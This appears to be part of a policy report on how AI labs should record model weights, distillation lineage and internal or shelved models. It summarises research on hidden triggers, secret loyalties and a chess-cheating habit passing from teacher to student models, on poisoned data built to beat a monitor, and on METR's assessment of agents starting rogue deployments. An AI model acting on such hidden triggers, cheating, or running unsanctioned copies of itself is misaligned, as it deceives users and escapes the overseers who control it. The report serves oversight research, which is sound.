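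Both safeguards also depend on a good registry. A lab can restrict access to helpful-only models only if it knows which files they are. If an engineer fine-tunes the refusals out of a released model and saves the result under an ordinary name, a rule based on a list of helpful-only models will not cover it. Logs help if they record exactly which weights produced each response, but they may not record use by someone who copies the weights and runs them outside the lab's usual service.

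### Which weights Anthropic promises to keep

In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving, for at least as long as the company exists, the weights of every model it had released publicly and every model it deployed for significant internal use from then on. Its reasons included the value of old models for research, users' attachment to particular models, and the possibility that models have interests of their own. The commitment amounts to a short list of weights that need a lasting record, though oversight was not its main purpose.

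It is also one of the few rules that treat internal models the same as released ones. The example lab would have to keep C, its released version, and almost certainly E, which staff use for research. It would have to keep D, the small student model, if it released D or used it heavily. Whether it would have to keep B, the helpful-only version, depends on what "significant" means. A version that a researcher loads for one afternoon would probably not qualify, but there is a strong case for keeping one that conducts thousands of test conversations, as Anthropic's did.

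To keep this promise, a lab needs an internal record of which models staff have used and how much. Otherwise it cannot tell which internal models have been used enough to require preservation. The commitment does not require Anthropic to publish this record or show it to an auditor. If Anthropic allowed it, an outsider could check that a released model's weights still exist, but would not know which internal models to ask about.

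The rule also leaves out weights that matter because of how someone could use them later. The lab could delete A's finished weights and all the earlier checkpoints if staff had used them only to make other models, although an investigator might need them to find out at which stage someone tampered with C. It could also delete F, the run it stopped early, which would at least prevent anyone from resuming the training. If the lab kept F, the commitment would give it no reason to record that F existed.

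## Distilled copies: what a student inherits and why its parents must be recorded

The versions described in a system card usually come from one base, so anyone with the files can see that they are related. A distilled model, however, can get much of its ability from another model without sharing any weights with it. The example lab's student, D, has 30 billion parameters and started from new weights, so comparing its file with that of its teacher, C, would show no match. Yet experiments since 2025 have found that students can pick up their teachers' preferences, skills and hidden triggers, sometimes from data that appear unrelated to those traits. A lab therefore needs to record a student's teachers when it trains the student, because it may be impossible to identify them later.

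### The main methods and what they leave on file

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. In classical distillation, the student learns to match the teacher's whole list of probabilities. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, give the quantity that training reduces at each point in the text:

−Σ q(token) × ln p(token)

Here q is the teacher's probability for a token, p is the student's, and the sum covers all tokens. Suppose that after "My favourite animal is the", the teacher gives "owl" 60%, "cat" 30% and "dog" 10%, while the student gives them 20%, 50% and 30%. The sum is 1.29, and it would fall to its minimum of 0.90 if the student matched the teacher exactly. The student also learns that "cat" was the teacher's second choice, which it could not have learned from the word "owl" alone.

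A simpler method is to fine-tune the student on text the teacher generated, treating each answer as correct. This doesn't require access to the teacher's probabilities, so it also works when the teacher is another company's model. In a third method, the student generates its own answers, the teacher or another model grades them, and reinforcement learning makes the student more likely to produce answers like those with high grades.

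The training method can make a large difference to how much a student gains from the same teacher. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) used a student with 4 billion parameters that solved 15.6% of problems from four mathematics competitions before training, and a teacher that solved 56.5%. Fine-tuning on the teacher's text raised the student's score to 17.3%, while a method that used the teacher's probabilities on the student's own answers raised it to 32.8%. The second method changed both the text and the type of feedback, so the gain does not come from the probabilities alone. The paper also tested grading against a checklist of 4 to 12 items, which required only text from the teacher.

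| Method | What the student trains on | What may remain on file |
|---|---|---|
| Matching saved probabilities | The teacher's probabilities at each token | A very large file of probabilities |
| Matching probabilities during training | The same, calculated as needed, often for the student's own text | The student's text and the settings of the training job |
| Training on text | The teacher's answers | Ordinary text, perhaps with no sign of who wrote it |
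| Grading | Scores for the student's answers | The student's text, the scores and any checklist |

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes labs saving either the teacher's full list of probabilities for each training token or, to save space, only the few most likely choices. Even the shorter list takes a lot of storage. If the example lab had saved C's 32 most likely choices at each of the 2 trillion tokens C wrote for D, at six bytes per choice, the file would take up 384 terabytes, compared with about 8 terabytes for the text alone at four bytes per token.

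A lab that calculates the probabilities during training may never save them. DeepSeek compared its student with more than ten teachers on answers that the student had written. Because the student wrote the answers, an investigator who found only those from such a run would need the training job's settings to learn that there had been any teachers.

The student's ability is also a poor clue to which model taught it. According to Song and Zheng, a stronger teacher can produce a weaker student when the gap between them is large.

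### How a preference for owls passed through lists of numbers

The best-known evidence that students inherit traits their training data does not mention comes from *Subliminal Learning*, by Cloud and colleagues (2025). In the first stage of their main experiment, they gave a teacher model a system prompt saying that it loved owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They then filtered its answers to remove any reference to owls. Finally, they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model, without the owl prompt, on the filtered numbers. When they asked this student about its favourite animal, it showed the teacher's preference for owls. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) later followed the same three stages in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*.

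Several research groups have since repeated the experiment and measured the change. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) told a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, that it loved a particular animal. They collected 10,000 number lists from it, discarding any answer that contained anything except three-digit numbers and separators. They then asked the student 50 questions, 100 times each. Before training, 8.9% of its answers mentioned wolves. After training on lists from a teacher told that it loved wolves, up to 50.4% did when training and testing both used Qwen's default system prompt. Up to 97.9% did when both used a prompt telling the model that it was ChatGPT.

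The filter did not obviously fail. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues asked other language models to judge the data and also showed a model many examples in its prompt, but neither method identified the preference. Shuffling the numbers within each answer eliminated the effect, which suggests that the signal depended on the order of the numbers as well as how often each one appeared.

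The effect depended on teacher and student having the same base model. When the teacher was GPT-4.1 and the student a Qwen model, the preference for owls did not transfer. In *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, Jürß and Liò (2026) summarise Cloud and colleagues' theoretical explanation as an alignment between two directions of training.

Teacher and student start from the same weights. Training for the trait then moves the teacher's weights by a small amount, Δ. On any input, the teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about JΔ, where J is a table of how much each output changes when each weight changes. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its weights move by a positive multiple of JᵀJΔ. Multiplying this by Δ shows whether the student has moved in the teacher's direction:

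Δ · JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|² ≥ 0

A square cannot be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the input. If the teacher acquired its trait in one small step that reduced some measure of error, the student's step will, to a first approximation, either reduce the same error or leave it unchanged. This holds even if the input is a list of numbers and the trait is a love of owls. But if the student starts from different weights from the teacher's, it has a different J, so the two tables no longer combine into a square and the result can be positive or negative.

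The proof covers one small step, whereas real fine-tuning takes many. It also allows the effect to be zero, so it cannot predict which traits a student will acquire. But it does explain why a shared base matters so much. Hadley and Gultepe found further support for this by adding random noise to a model's weights and using the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. The transfer of animal preferences became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. If the transfer depended on meaningful associations, such as cats with the number nine, noise should have weakened it. The result suggests that the signal depends largely on accidental quirks of the weights, and that a student can pick up the signal only if it shares those quirks.

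### Replications and limits from 2026

Later experiments found that skills can transfer as well as preferences. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count letters, then fine-tuned a student on the teacher's answers to 11,000 unrelated instructions. The student's counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to 59.8% in the best arrangement. In the ordinary arrangement it reached 44.1%, compared with 26.6% for a student taught by the original model. A student with a different base model, trained on the kind of data the ordinary teacher produced, scored 9.5%, almost the same as its control.

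In one experiment, a teacher with a hidden trigger answered in French if a prompt contained a woman's name and in English otherwise. After training on number sequences with no names and no French, the students answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names and never on prompts with men's names. In another experiment, a teacher that cheated at computer chess passed on the habit through numbers. Its students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

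The chess students and most of the French-speaking ones were trained on the teacher's probabilities. A student trained only on the teacher's text needed 50 times as many number sequences to acquire the French trigger, and even then it responded to the trigger at most 17% of the time. The distillation method is therefore worth recording, because it affects how much a student is likely to inherit.

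There are strong reasons to doubt that this happens much in ordinary training. Most of the experiments used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes a model's weights and trains a much smaller set of numbers that the software adds to them. Nief and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. When they removed the system prompt that one student had seen in training, the share of its answers that mentioned wolves fell from 50.4% to 12.9%. Blank and colleagues also found the effect only with low-rank training. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) notes that demonstrations usually need tens of thousands of examples.

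Replications disagree on whether transfer occurs in Llama 3.1. Nief and colleagues found none, whereas Hadley and Gultepe reached a preference of almost 100% for some animals in the 8-billion-parameter version. Hadley and Gultepe used three times as many examples and tuned their training settings for each model, which may account for the difference. If so, a failed attempt at transfer is weak evidence that a teacher is harmless.

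The condition that both models share a base also has exceptions. Jürß and Liò describe experiments by Draganov and colleagues in which a bias passed between the Gemma and GPT families. The teacher gave concise answers to varied questions, and Draganov and colleagues removed every explicit mention of the bias. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) attributes transfer between different models to the breadth of the questions. The mechanism is probably different from the one in the owl experiment. Varied answers can express an attitude through word choice and emphasis, which any model can learn, while bare numbers can express very little.

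An auditor who knows the teacher's trait may also look for the wrong thing in the student. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested preferences for 30 colours and found that students often became more likely to name a related colour, either in addition to the teacher's preferred colour or instead of it.

This evidence suggests that the risks differ between the example lab's models. D is a different size from C, and the lab trained all its weights from scratch, so D is unlikely to inherit anything through the accidental quirks that the owl experiment relied on. But C generated 2 trillion tokens for D, presumably on all sorts of subjects, and D could learn C's attitudes from those in the ordinary way. The owl experiment applies more directly to B, C and E, which all descend from A. If the lab fine-tuned next month's version of C on text generated by E, teacher and student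 would share a base. Most of a lab's variants share a base in this way, as did DeepSeek's specialists and the student that combined them.

Dubiński and colleagues present their results as proof that complex traits can transfer between models. They raise the possibility that a secret loyalty could transfer too, but their results don't show that this would happen easily, and they do not know how much transfer matters for the larger and more varied datasets that companies use. Recording a teacher's name takes so little effort that even a small chance of inheritance justifies it.

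### Why a clean dataset is not enough

Even if a lab screens all its training data, its registry should record who or what produced the data as well as whether it passed. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) showed that data can pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production and still make a small research model misaligned. The data came from a deliberate attempt to beat the monitor, and Anthropic has other defences. But if a screen missed something and the registry recorded only "passed screening", an investigator couldn't use it to trace the data to its source.

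A lab also needs to record the whole data mixture for each training stage, including the proportions, rather than only keeping a separate file on each dataset, so that someone could test the combination later. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that the same examples can have little effect in one training set and a much larger effect in another, depending on the data around them. Two datasets could therefore each look harmless in separate tests and still cause problems when combined.

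Screening training data is still worth doing. Lamerton and Roger (2026) found in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* that monitoring the data could identify the examples behind a hidden loyalty that auditors missed when they questioned the model.

### Working out a missing lineage

If a lab has lost a model's history, or somebody has falsified it, an investigator can look for relatives by comparing weights. This works best for models made by low-rank adaptation, because of how the method changes each table of weights. As Nief and colleagues set it out, the new table is

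W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

where W₀ is the original table, B and A are two thin tables (unrelated to the example lab's artifacts), α sets the size of the change, and r is the rank. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights and a rank of 8, the two thin tables contain 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% of the 16.8 million in the original. If the investigator subtracts W₀ from W, all 4,096 columns of the result are combinations of just eight patterns. Two unrelated models would practically never differ in such a simple way.

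Training all the weights leaves no such pattern, though a lightly fine-tuned model's weights should still be close to its parent's. The comparison becomes less certain after long further training, such as the 10^25 FLOP that turned B into E. Someone could also disguise a copy by consistently rearranging the neurons within a layer. Their order is arbitrary, so the model would behave just as before, but a number-by-number comparison would find little resemblance. A more careful test could try to match the neurons first.

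The comparison fails completely for D because its tables are a different size from C's and it started from different numbers. This is usual for a small student of a large teacher.

An investigator who knows a student's starting weights can sometimes identify the traits it inherited, though not which teacher they came from. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) identified acquired traits from how low-rank training had changed the student, without using the training data. Hadley and Gultepe had mixed results with a related approach. They created some teachers with a system prompt and others with a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers added to a model's internal calculations. The change in the steered teachers' students closely matched the vector, but the prompted teachers' students showed no such match, even though they had acquired their teachers' preference at least as strongly.

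Behaviour provides weaker evidence of lineage. Blank and colleagues extracted steering vectors for ten traits from Qwen and OLMo models and tested whether each vector made text from either model easier to predict. The vectors helped most reliably with text from the model they came from, while OLMo's vectors made Qwen's number lists harder to predict. An investigator could use this test to judge which of two known models had written a dataset. But the test requires a list of candidate models, and the results were averaged over the traits, so they don't show how often an investigator would pick the wrong model.

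The owl experiment could also serve as a rough test of whether two models share a base model. They probably do if one picks up a trait from the other by training on number sequences the other generated. They may still share a base if the transfer fails, because many attempts fail for other reasons. Even a successful transfer would not show that either model had been distilled from the other.

Jürß and Liò report error rates for a related task, finding the topic of a hidden bias in a dataset. Their software converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, subtracts the numbers for a clean model's answer to the same question, and averages the differences. It then finds the 20 topics closest to that average. When they had a clean version of the teacher for comparison, at least one of those topics was related to the true bias for 97% of datasets, with false alarms in 7%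 of checks for other biases. When they did not know the teacher and had to compare against other models, the best version of the method succeeded for 57% of datasets, with 11% false alarms.

Suppose an auditor uses this method to check 1,000 datasets for one bias, which 10 of them contain. With the teacher on record, the auditor would expect to find nearly all 10 and get about 69 false alarms. Without that record, the auditor would expect to find about 6 and get 109 false alarms. These figures are probably optimistic, because each dataset Jürß and Liò tested carried a single bias throughout, while a real one might be only partly affected. Even so, their results show a practical benefit from recording teachers, since the same data was much easier to check when the teacher was known.

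### What a lineage entry should hold

Existing rules require only parts of this information. The old bank guidance would have let the lab complete D's entry without naming C, and the EU excludes the compute used to train a teacher from the student's total. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) comes closer. It proposes that developers disclose whether their internal models are fine-tuned or distilled variants of the models on sale, partly so that outsiders can trace how abilities and behaviour pass from one generation to the next. Its definition of an internally deployed model includes any model that generates training data inside the lab, even if customers can use it too, so C would count while it was generating text for D.

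For a registry, four fields would cover most of what an investigator would need.

| Field | What to record | Example: D |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | The exact weights at the start of each training stage, or "new" | New |
| Teachers | Exact weights, system prompt and other settings; method of distillation; amount of output used | C, through text only, 2 trillion tokens |
| Graders | The same details for every model that scored answers or chose which data to keep | None in the example |
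| Data sources | The origin of each dataset, its share of the mixture and any filtering | C's text, 13%; the other 13 trillion tokens, 87%, listed by source |

The teacher's settings matter because the owl-loving teacher had the same weights as the student, so an entry that named only the weights would not distinguish that teacher from a normal one. The problem also comes up in routine work, such as the self-distillation Song and Zheng describe, in which a lab gives a model extra information, such as a worked solution, and trains the same model to give similar answers without it. The teacher and the student start as one registry entry, and only the prompt shows what the student was supposed to learn.

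The registry should record graders in their own field because a model can influence a student without writing any of its training data. Jürß and Liò describe a method by Aden-Ali and colleagues that starts with ordinary pairs of better and worse answers. It keeps only the pairs in which a biased model favours the better answer more strongly than an unbiased model does. A student trained on the remaining pairs can acquire the bias. If the example lab had used E to judge which web pages were good enough to train D on, the data sources would look ordinary, and E would appear in D's history only as a grader.

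A model's registry entry only needs to point to its parents' entries, not repeat its whole ancestry. D's entry can point to C's, which points to A's. If the teacher belongs to another company, the lab cannot record its weights. It should instead record the most precise name available and the dates of use, because one product name can cover several sets of weights, as GPT-4o did.

Some ancestors will be missing from the record however careful the lab is. The 13 trillion tokens that C did not write probably include text that other models wrote and people posted online, and the lab has no reliable way to list those models. It can record when and where it collected the text, which would at least rule out models that did not exist by then.

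Charnock and colleagues suggest giving information about model families to auditors and regulators first and publishing it after a short delay, to limit what competitors could learn from it. The concern lasts longer for a teacher that the lab never intends to release, and D's entry would be the only place where an outsider might learn that such a teacher existed.

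## Models that never leave the lab: internal tools and shelved training runs

Frontier labs regularly hold models that are more capable than anything they sell, and outsiders usually hear of them only when the lab announces them. Some are early versions of a coming product. Others are never released and serve as research tools or teachers for smaller models, or are simply files left over from an abandoned training run. In 2026 the testing organisation METR published the closest outside look so far at the models four companies were using in-house, but it relied on those companies to show it the right models.

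### Capable models that outsiders heard about late

On 19 July 2025 Alexander Wei, a researcher at OpenAI, announced on social media that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. Three former medallists who graded its proofs for OpenAI judged that it had solved five of the six problems. OpenAI did not plan to release a model with that much mathematical ability for many months, and said that GPT-5, which came out in August, was a different model. Nobody outside OpenAI could use the olympiad model or check which weights had written the proofs.

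Anthropic staff were using Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026 at the latest, but the company didn't announce it until 7 April. The public first heard of it in late March, when Fortune reported on a draft announcement that Anthropic had accidentally left in a publicly accessible data store. Anthropic later disclosed, in statements collected by Charnock and colleagues, that it had set aside 24 hours to stress-test the model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend, before opening it to wide internal use. It also reported an average fourfold gain in staff productivity.

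On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government before telling the public that they had models able to do this.

The public learned of these models because a company announced them or revealed them by mistake, so they are a poor guide to how many others exist. An olympiad medal is good publicity, but a lab has much less reason to announce an internal model that does useful, dull work. Insiders with a private model would have strong reason to keep it secret.

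### METR's look inside four companies

METR began planning regular assessments of the frontier AI industry in 2025. Its *november 2025 progress report* (2025) lists risk assessment as a new line of work. The first assessment, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), was a pilot covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March.

A model that a lab never releases may never get a system card. METR's pilot assessed companies rather than products, starting from a date and examining the AI that each company was using internally at that time. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, regardless of releases. METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) argues that this is much more promising for assessing misalignment than the usual practice of studying one model when it goes on sale. Mythos Preview supports the argument, because its internal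 use overlapped with METR's window, while a review that waited for the announcement would have started in April.

Each company gave METR access to its "most capable internal model(s)", including their raw chains of thought (the text a model writes while working through a problem). The companies also shared non-public information about what those models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast capabilities were improving. METR combined this with its own tests, public documents and the findings of a researcher who had worked inside Anthropic in a separate project.

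METR mainly wanted to know whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without any human's knowledge or permission. It concluded that agents in use at the time could plausibly have started a small one, but could not have made it very hard to shut down, or hidden a large one from an active investigation by the company.

A rogue deployment could run on weights already in the registry, so even with a complete list of weights, the overseer would not know that an extra copy was running. METR's reassurance about investigations applies only to AI agents. Human insiders may control the records that an investigator would consult, and some might be able to stop an investigation from starting.

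METR's executive summary does not give a test for "most capable" or name the models. It refers to models "that participants shared", which suggests that the companies chose them. The lack of a test hardly matters when a company has one model that is clearly the strongest, but it matters more when one model is best at mathematics and another at breaking into computers, or when the strongest model is still in training. Which model is most capable can also change quickly. If Mythos Preview entered internal use on 24 February, Anthropic's most capable model changed during METR's four weeks.

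The example lab would presumably have shown METR its research agent, E. It could have answered METR's request honestly without mentioning B, the helpful-only version, because E is more skilled, or F, the run it stopped early, because nobody was using it. But an overseer worried about a malicious insider would want to know about B, and one worried that someone might restart the stopped run would want to know about F.

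### How much the companies could keep out

METR wrote each company a private report, and the company then decided which non-public facts METR could publish. No company had the right to approve the public report as a whole. The companies received a draft a week before publication, and METR made small corrections and additions in response. This gave METR more editorial independence than it had under earlier arrangements, when some companies could review and approve its evaluation reports.

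But METR also let any company leave silently, for any reason, until the company had approved the use of its non-public information. A company could therefore have left because it disliked the direction of the questions, and readers can infer very little from any company's absence. METR's home page lists Amazon as a fifth partner in pilot risk assessments without specifying the exercise, and Amazon may have taken part in separate work.

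METR told readers about a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It acknowledges that this judgement was subjective and that it set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions because it needed good relations with the companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

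METR may have known more about a company's internal models than it could publish. For example, a company might have told METR about five internal models and then removed the number from the public version of the report. If the number made no difference to the risk of a rogue deployment, METR could reasonably have published without mentioning the redaction, and readers would have no way to tell from the report how many models METR had heard about.

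### Whether METR could have found a model it was not shown

METR could probably have discovered a hidden model in the spring only by luck. An employee might have mentioned it, or the company's account of its progress might not have matched the models it supplied. A later announcement could also have exposed the omission, as Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview would have if the company had not told METR about the model. Brundage and colleagues had warned in January that audits relying on documents and interviews cannot detect undisclosed systems. METR does not claim to have verified that the companies' lists were complete.

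METR went further at Anthropic later in the year. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access" to close the gap between what evaluators understand about its systems and what it understands itself. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of the information, including details of compute and training, was commercially sensitive.

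METR's work lasted from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's news summary *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, who held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

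That result is about the pace of progress, but the access could also have helped reveal an unlisted model. Someone who sees training compute and talks to engineers can notice a large unexplained run. However, the team did not set out to look for one, and it had less compute information than planned. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped a check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion on the subject. An explanation of where the compute went would have been a natural place to start looking for an unlisted model, although the check would not have counted models.

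Employee-like access is also limited because ordinary employees may not know about every model, especially one that a few senior people are hiding from them. An evaluator who sees what a typical engineer sees would have a good chance of finding a model that the company had neglected to mention, but probably not one that its staff had never heard of.

Outside readers also have to take more on trust than METR did. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR was able to disclose that the redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is an improvement on the spring, because readers know that evidence is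 missing and roughly what kind.

As part of the same work, METR read a private version of Anthropic's August risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's models was low as of 15 July, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, sixteen weeks after the date it covered, and Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 four days later.

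Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based a lighter review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, entirely on Anthropic's internal report. They worked under older terms that let Anthropic veto publication, though it made no redactions. Reviewers who read only a company's own account can assess its reasoning about the models described there, but they have no way to find others.

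METR has since proposed a standard set of questions for developers in *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*. The questions cover incidents inside the company, whether training may be hiding worse misalignment, whether internal agents could get away with serious harm, and how much automation is speeding up progress. An assessor needs to know about the strongest internal models to answer them, but doesn't need a full list of models, so someone else would have to ask for one.

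### Two definitions of an internal model

Researchers disagree about which models a rule on internal deployment should cover. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available "exclusively for the developing organization". It limits its proposals to highly advanced systems with broad capabilities, arguing that small specialised ones rarely pose severe risks.

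Charnock and colleagues instead count any model that performs "privileged tasks" inside the lab, meaning tasks that materially shape its research, development or infrastructure. These include AI research, machine learning engineering, generating training data, evaluating models, safety research, and maintaining the core systems for developing and running models. They reserve the term "unreleased models" for those that only, or almost only, the developer can use.

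| Artifact | Stix and colleagues | Charnock and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A, finished weights | Counts only if staff use them | Counts only if they do privileged work |
| A, 199 earlier checkpoints | Dropped while they are backups | Dropped while they are backups |
| B, the helpful-only version | Counts if staff use it | Counts if it helps to evaluate other models or do safety research |
| C, the released version | Dropped, unless staff have a different system built on it | Counts, because it wrote training data for D |
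| D, the student | Probably dropped, because it is small | Counts only if it does privileged work |
| E, the research agent | Counts | Counts |
| F, the run stopped early | Dropped while nobody uses it | Dropped while nobody uses it |

C's case is complicated by how Stix and colleagues define "AI system", which includes prompts and databases as well as weights. If staff had a version of C with its own instructions and a link to the company's private code, that system would be available only to them, even though customers were using the same weights. A registry of systems could therefore have two entries where a registry of weights had one.

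E counts under both definitions, but a small change in who uses it, or for what, would make it count under only one. If the lab lent E to one outside partner, its use would no longer be exclusive and it would not meet Stix and colleagues' definition, though the risks from its use inside the lab would not change. Mythos Preview changed similarly in April, when Anthropic opened it to selected organisations but not to the general public. Charnock and colleagues reject the exclusivity condition because a model's autonomy inside the lab, and the controls on it, matter whether or not customers can use it too.

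Charnock and colleagues' own definition has the opposite weakness. Suppose a few executives stopped using E for research and used it only to plan how to gain political power. E would no longer be doing any task on the list, so their definition would no longer cover it, though Stix and colleagues' still would. Charnock and colleagues expect that models available only to the developer will very probably do privileged work. That is surely right for ordinary research models, but not for a model used as E is here, which is the kind an overseer concerned about coups most needs to find.

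A registry can list any weights that meet either definition, so it doesn't have to choose between them. This would include B, C and E but still omit F, since both definitions depend on somebody using the model.

Charnock and colleagues propose that developers disclose how each internal model relates to those on sale. They say this would also let outsiders infer what safety training the internal model probably had. That inference could be badly wrong for E. The lab made E from B, which was never trained to refuse harmful requests as C was. But E and C both descend from A, so the lab could truthfully say that they belong to the same family, and a reader might assume that E had the same training as C. A family name helps an overseer only if the disclosure also identifies the weights the internal model started from.

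The four disclosures that Charnock and colleagues would put first include a broad account of how internal models' abilities differ from those of public models, but not the model family. They also considered asking how many internal deployments were active and how long each had lasted, but ranked these below questions about tasks, autonomy and monitoring.

That ranking makes sense for a report on how a lab uses AI, because readers can learn little from the number of models about how dangerous any of them is. It is less useful for checking whether the report is complete. An official who knew that a lab had nine internal models in March and eight in June could ask what had happened to the ninth. An official who had only a broad description of capabilities would have no similar discrepancy to ask about.

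Charnock and colleagues say little about the work of compiling the list. They expect most of the burden of reporting to come at the start, when a developer has to build an inventory of internal models and reconcile it with what is in use. After that, the developer would report every 90 days or after any significant change, whichever came first, a schedule close to the quarterly summaries that California and New York require. They prefer a regular report to a section in each system card because some internal models contribute to no particular release.

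They accept that outsiders would find the reports hard to verify, but think developers have weak incentives to mislead, partly because a written record could embarrass them later. This is plausible for a company acting as a whole, but much less so for insiders hiding a model from the colleagues who write the report.

### What a stopped run leaves behind

When a lab stops a pretraining run, the last checkpoint usually contains more than weights. The training software also saves its place in the data, the number of steps completed, and two running averages for each weight, which it uses to decide how far to move that weight next. In Adam, the most common method of this type, the software updates the averages at every step:

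m ← 0.9m + 0.1g

v ← 0.95v + 0.05g²

Here g is the slope of the model's error with respect to that weight. It shows which way to move the weight and how sensitive the error is to it. The software then changes the weight by an amount proportional to −m/√v, so a weight whose slopes keep pointing the same way moves further than one whose slopes keep reversing. The constants vary, but 0.9 and 0.95 are typical for large language models.

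If F had a trillion parameters, its weights would take up 2 terabytes at two bytes each. The two averages and the more precise copy of the weights used for training, at four bytes per number, would add 12 terabytes. The whole 14-terabyte checkpoint would fit on one large hard disk.

To resume training, an engineer loads these files onto enough processors and continues from the next step. This is still possible if the averages have been deleted. With the constants above, m mostly reflects about the last ten steps and v about the last twenty, so the software can rebuild both soon after a restart, and the engineer can begin with small updates to avoid damaging the weights. Losing the place in the data is also a minor problem for anyone who has fresh text. Only the weights would be very expensive to replace.

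Nor does anyone have to complete the original plan. Suppose F has the same design as A, which would mean that it stopped after 20 trillion of a planned 50 trillion tokens. Finishing the plan would take another 1.8×10^26 FLOP. But an engineer could skip to the settling phase that normally ends a run and spend just one trillion more tokens on it, which would take

6 × 10^12 × 10^12 = 6×10^24 FLOP.

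Turning the result into a helpful-only assistant, as the lab did with A, would take about 10^23 more. The total is around 2% of A's training compute. The finished F would probably be weaker than B, since it would have been trained on far less text. It could still be a strong model, and no customer, tester or official would have seen it.

If a lab cancels a run to free processors for another project, the last checkpoint is sound. If the lab stopped because the weights had become unstable, that checkpoint might be nearly worthless, and an engineer would want one from before the trouble started. The example lab kept only the last checkpoint, so F's value to an insider would depend heavily on why the run stopped, which the file itself may not reveal.

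### Shelved models that teach

A model can influence a lab's products even if the lab never sells it. For example, on 5 April 2025 Meta released two Llama 4 models and previewed a much larger one, Llama 4 Behemoth. Meta said Behemoth had 288 billion active parameters, was still in training, and had served as the teacher for Llama 4 Maverick, one of the two released models. Meta also said the Llama 4 training data totaled more than 30 trillion tokens. If Behemoth trained on 30 trillion, its pretraining took about 5×10^25 FLOP, five times the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

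The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2025 that Meta had delayed Behemoth because engineers were struggling to improve it enough. In July, the New York Times reported that Meta had finished training the model but held it back because of poor internal results, and that leaders of its new AI lab had discussed abandoning it for another model. Meta never announced a release. Meanwhile, anyone could download Maverick, including whatever it had learned from Behemoth.

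Meta said it saved compute by producing most of the teacher's predictions for Maverick while the teacher, Behemoth, was still in pretraining. Maverick therefore seems to have learned largely from a succession of unfinished versions of Behemoth. A registry entry that named only Behemoth's final weights would misidentify the source of most of those predictions. The lab would have to record Behemoth's training run and the range of steps during which it produced them.

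Claude 3.5 Opus is a less clear case. In June 2024, Anthropic announced that it would release the model, the largest of the Claude 3.5 family, later that year. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a podcast interview in November that this was still the plan, but the company never released it.

Press reports about Claude 3.5 Opus conflict. In November 2024, Bloomberg reported that Anthropic had trained the model and found it better than the previous version, but by less than it should have been given its size and cost. In December, the research firm SemiAnalysis reported that the model had performed well, and that Anthropic had kept it in-house to generate training data and help score answers for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a smaller model on sale. Amodei contradicted the claim about Sonnet in January 2025, writing that its training had not involved any larger or more expensive model.

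Amodei's statement is the best evidence about how Anthropic trained Sonnet, because he was in a position to know and SemiAnalysis did not publish documents. It does not establish whether Anthropic finished training 3.5 Opus or still has the weights. Anthropic's later promise to preserve models might not apply to an unreleased model from 2024. An auditor with access to Anthropic's registry could resolve the dispute about Sonnet in minutes if Sonnet's entry named every teacher and grader.

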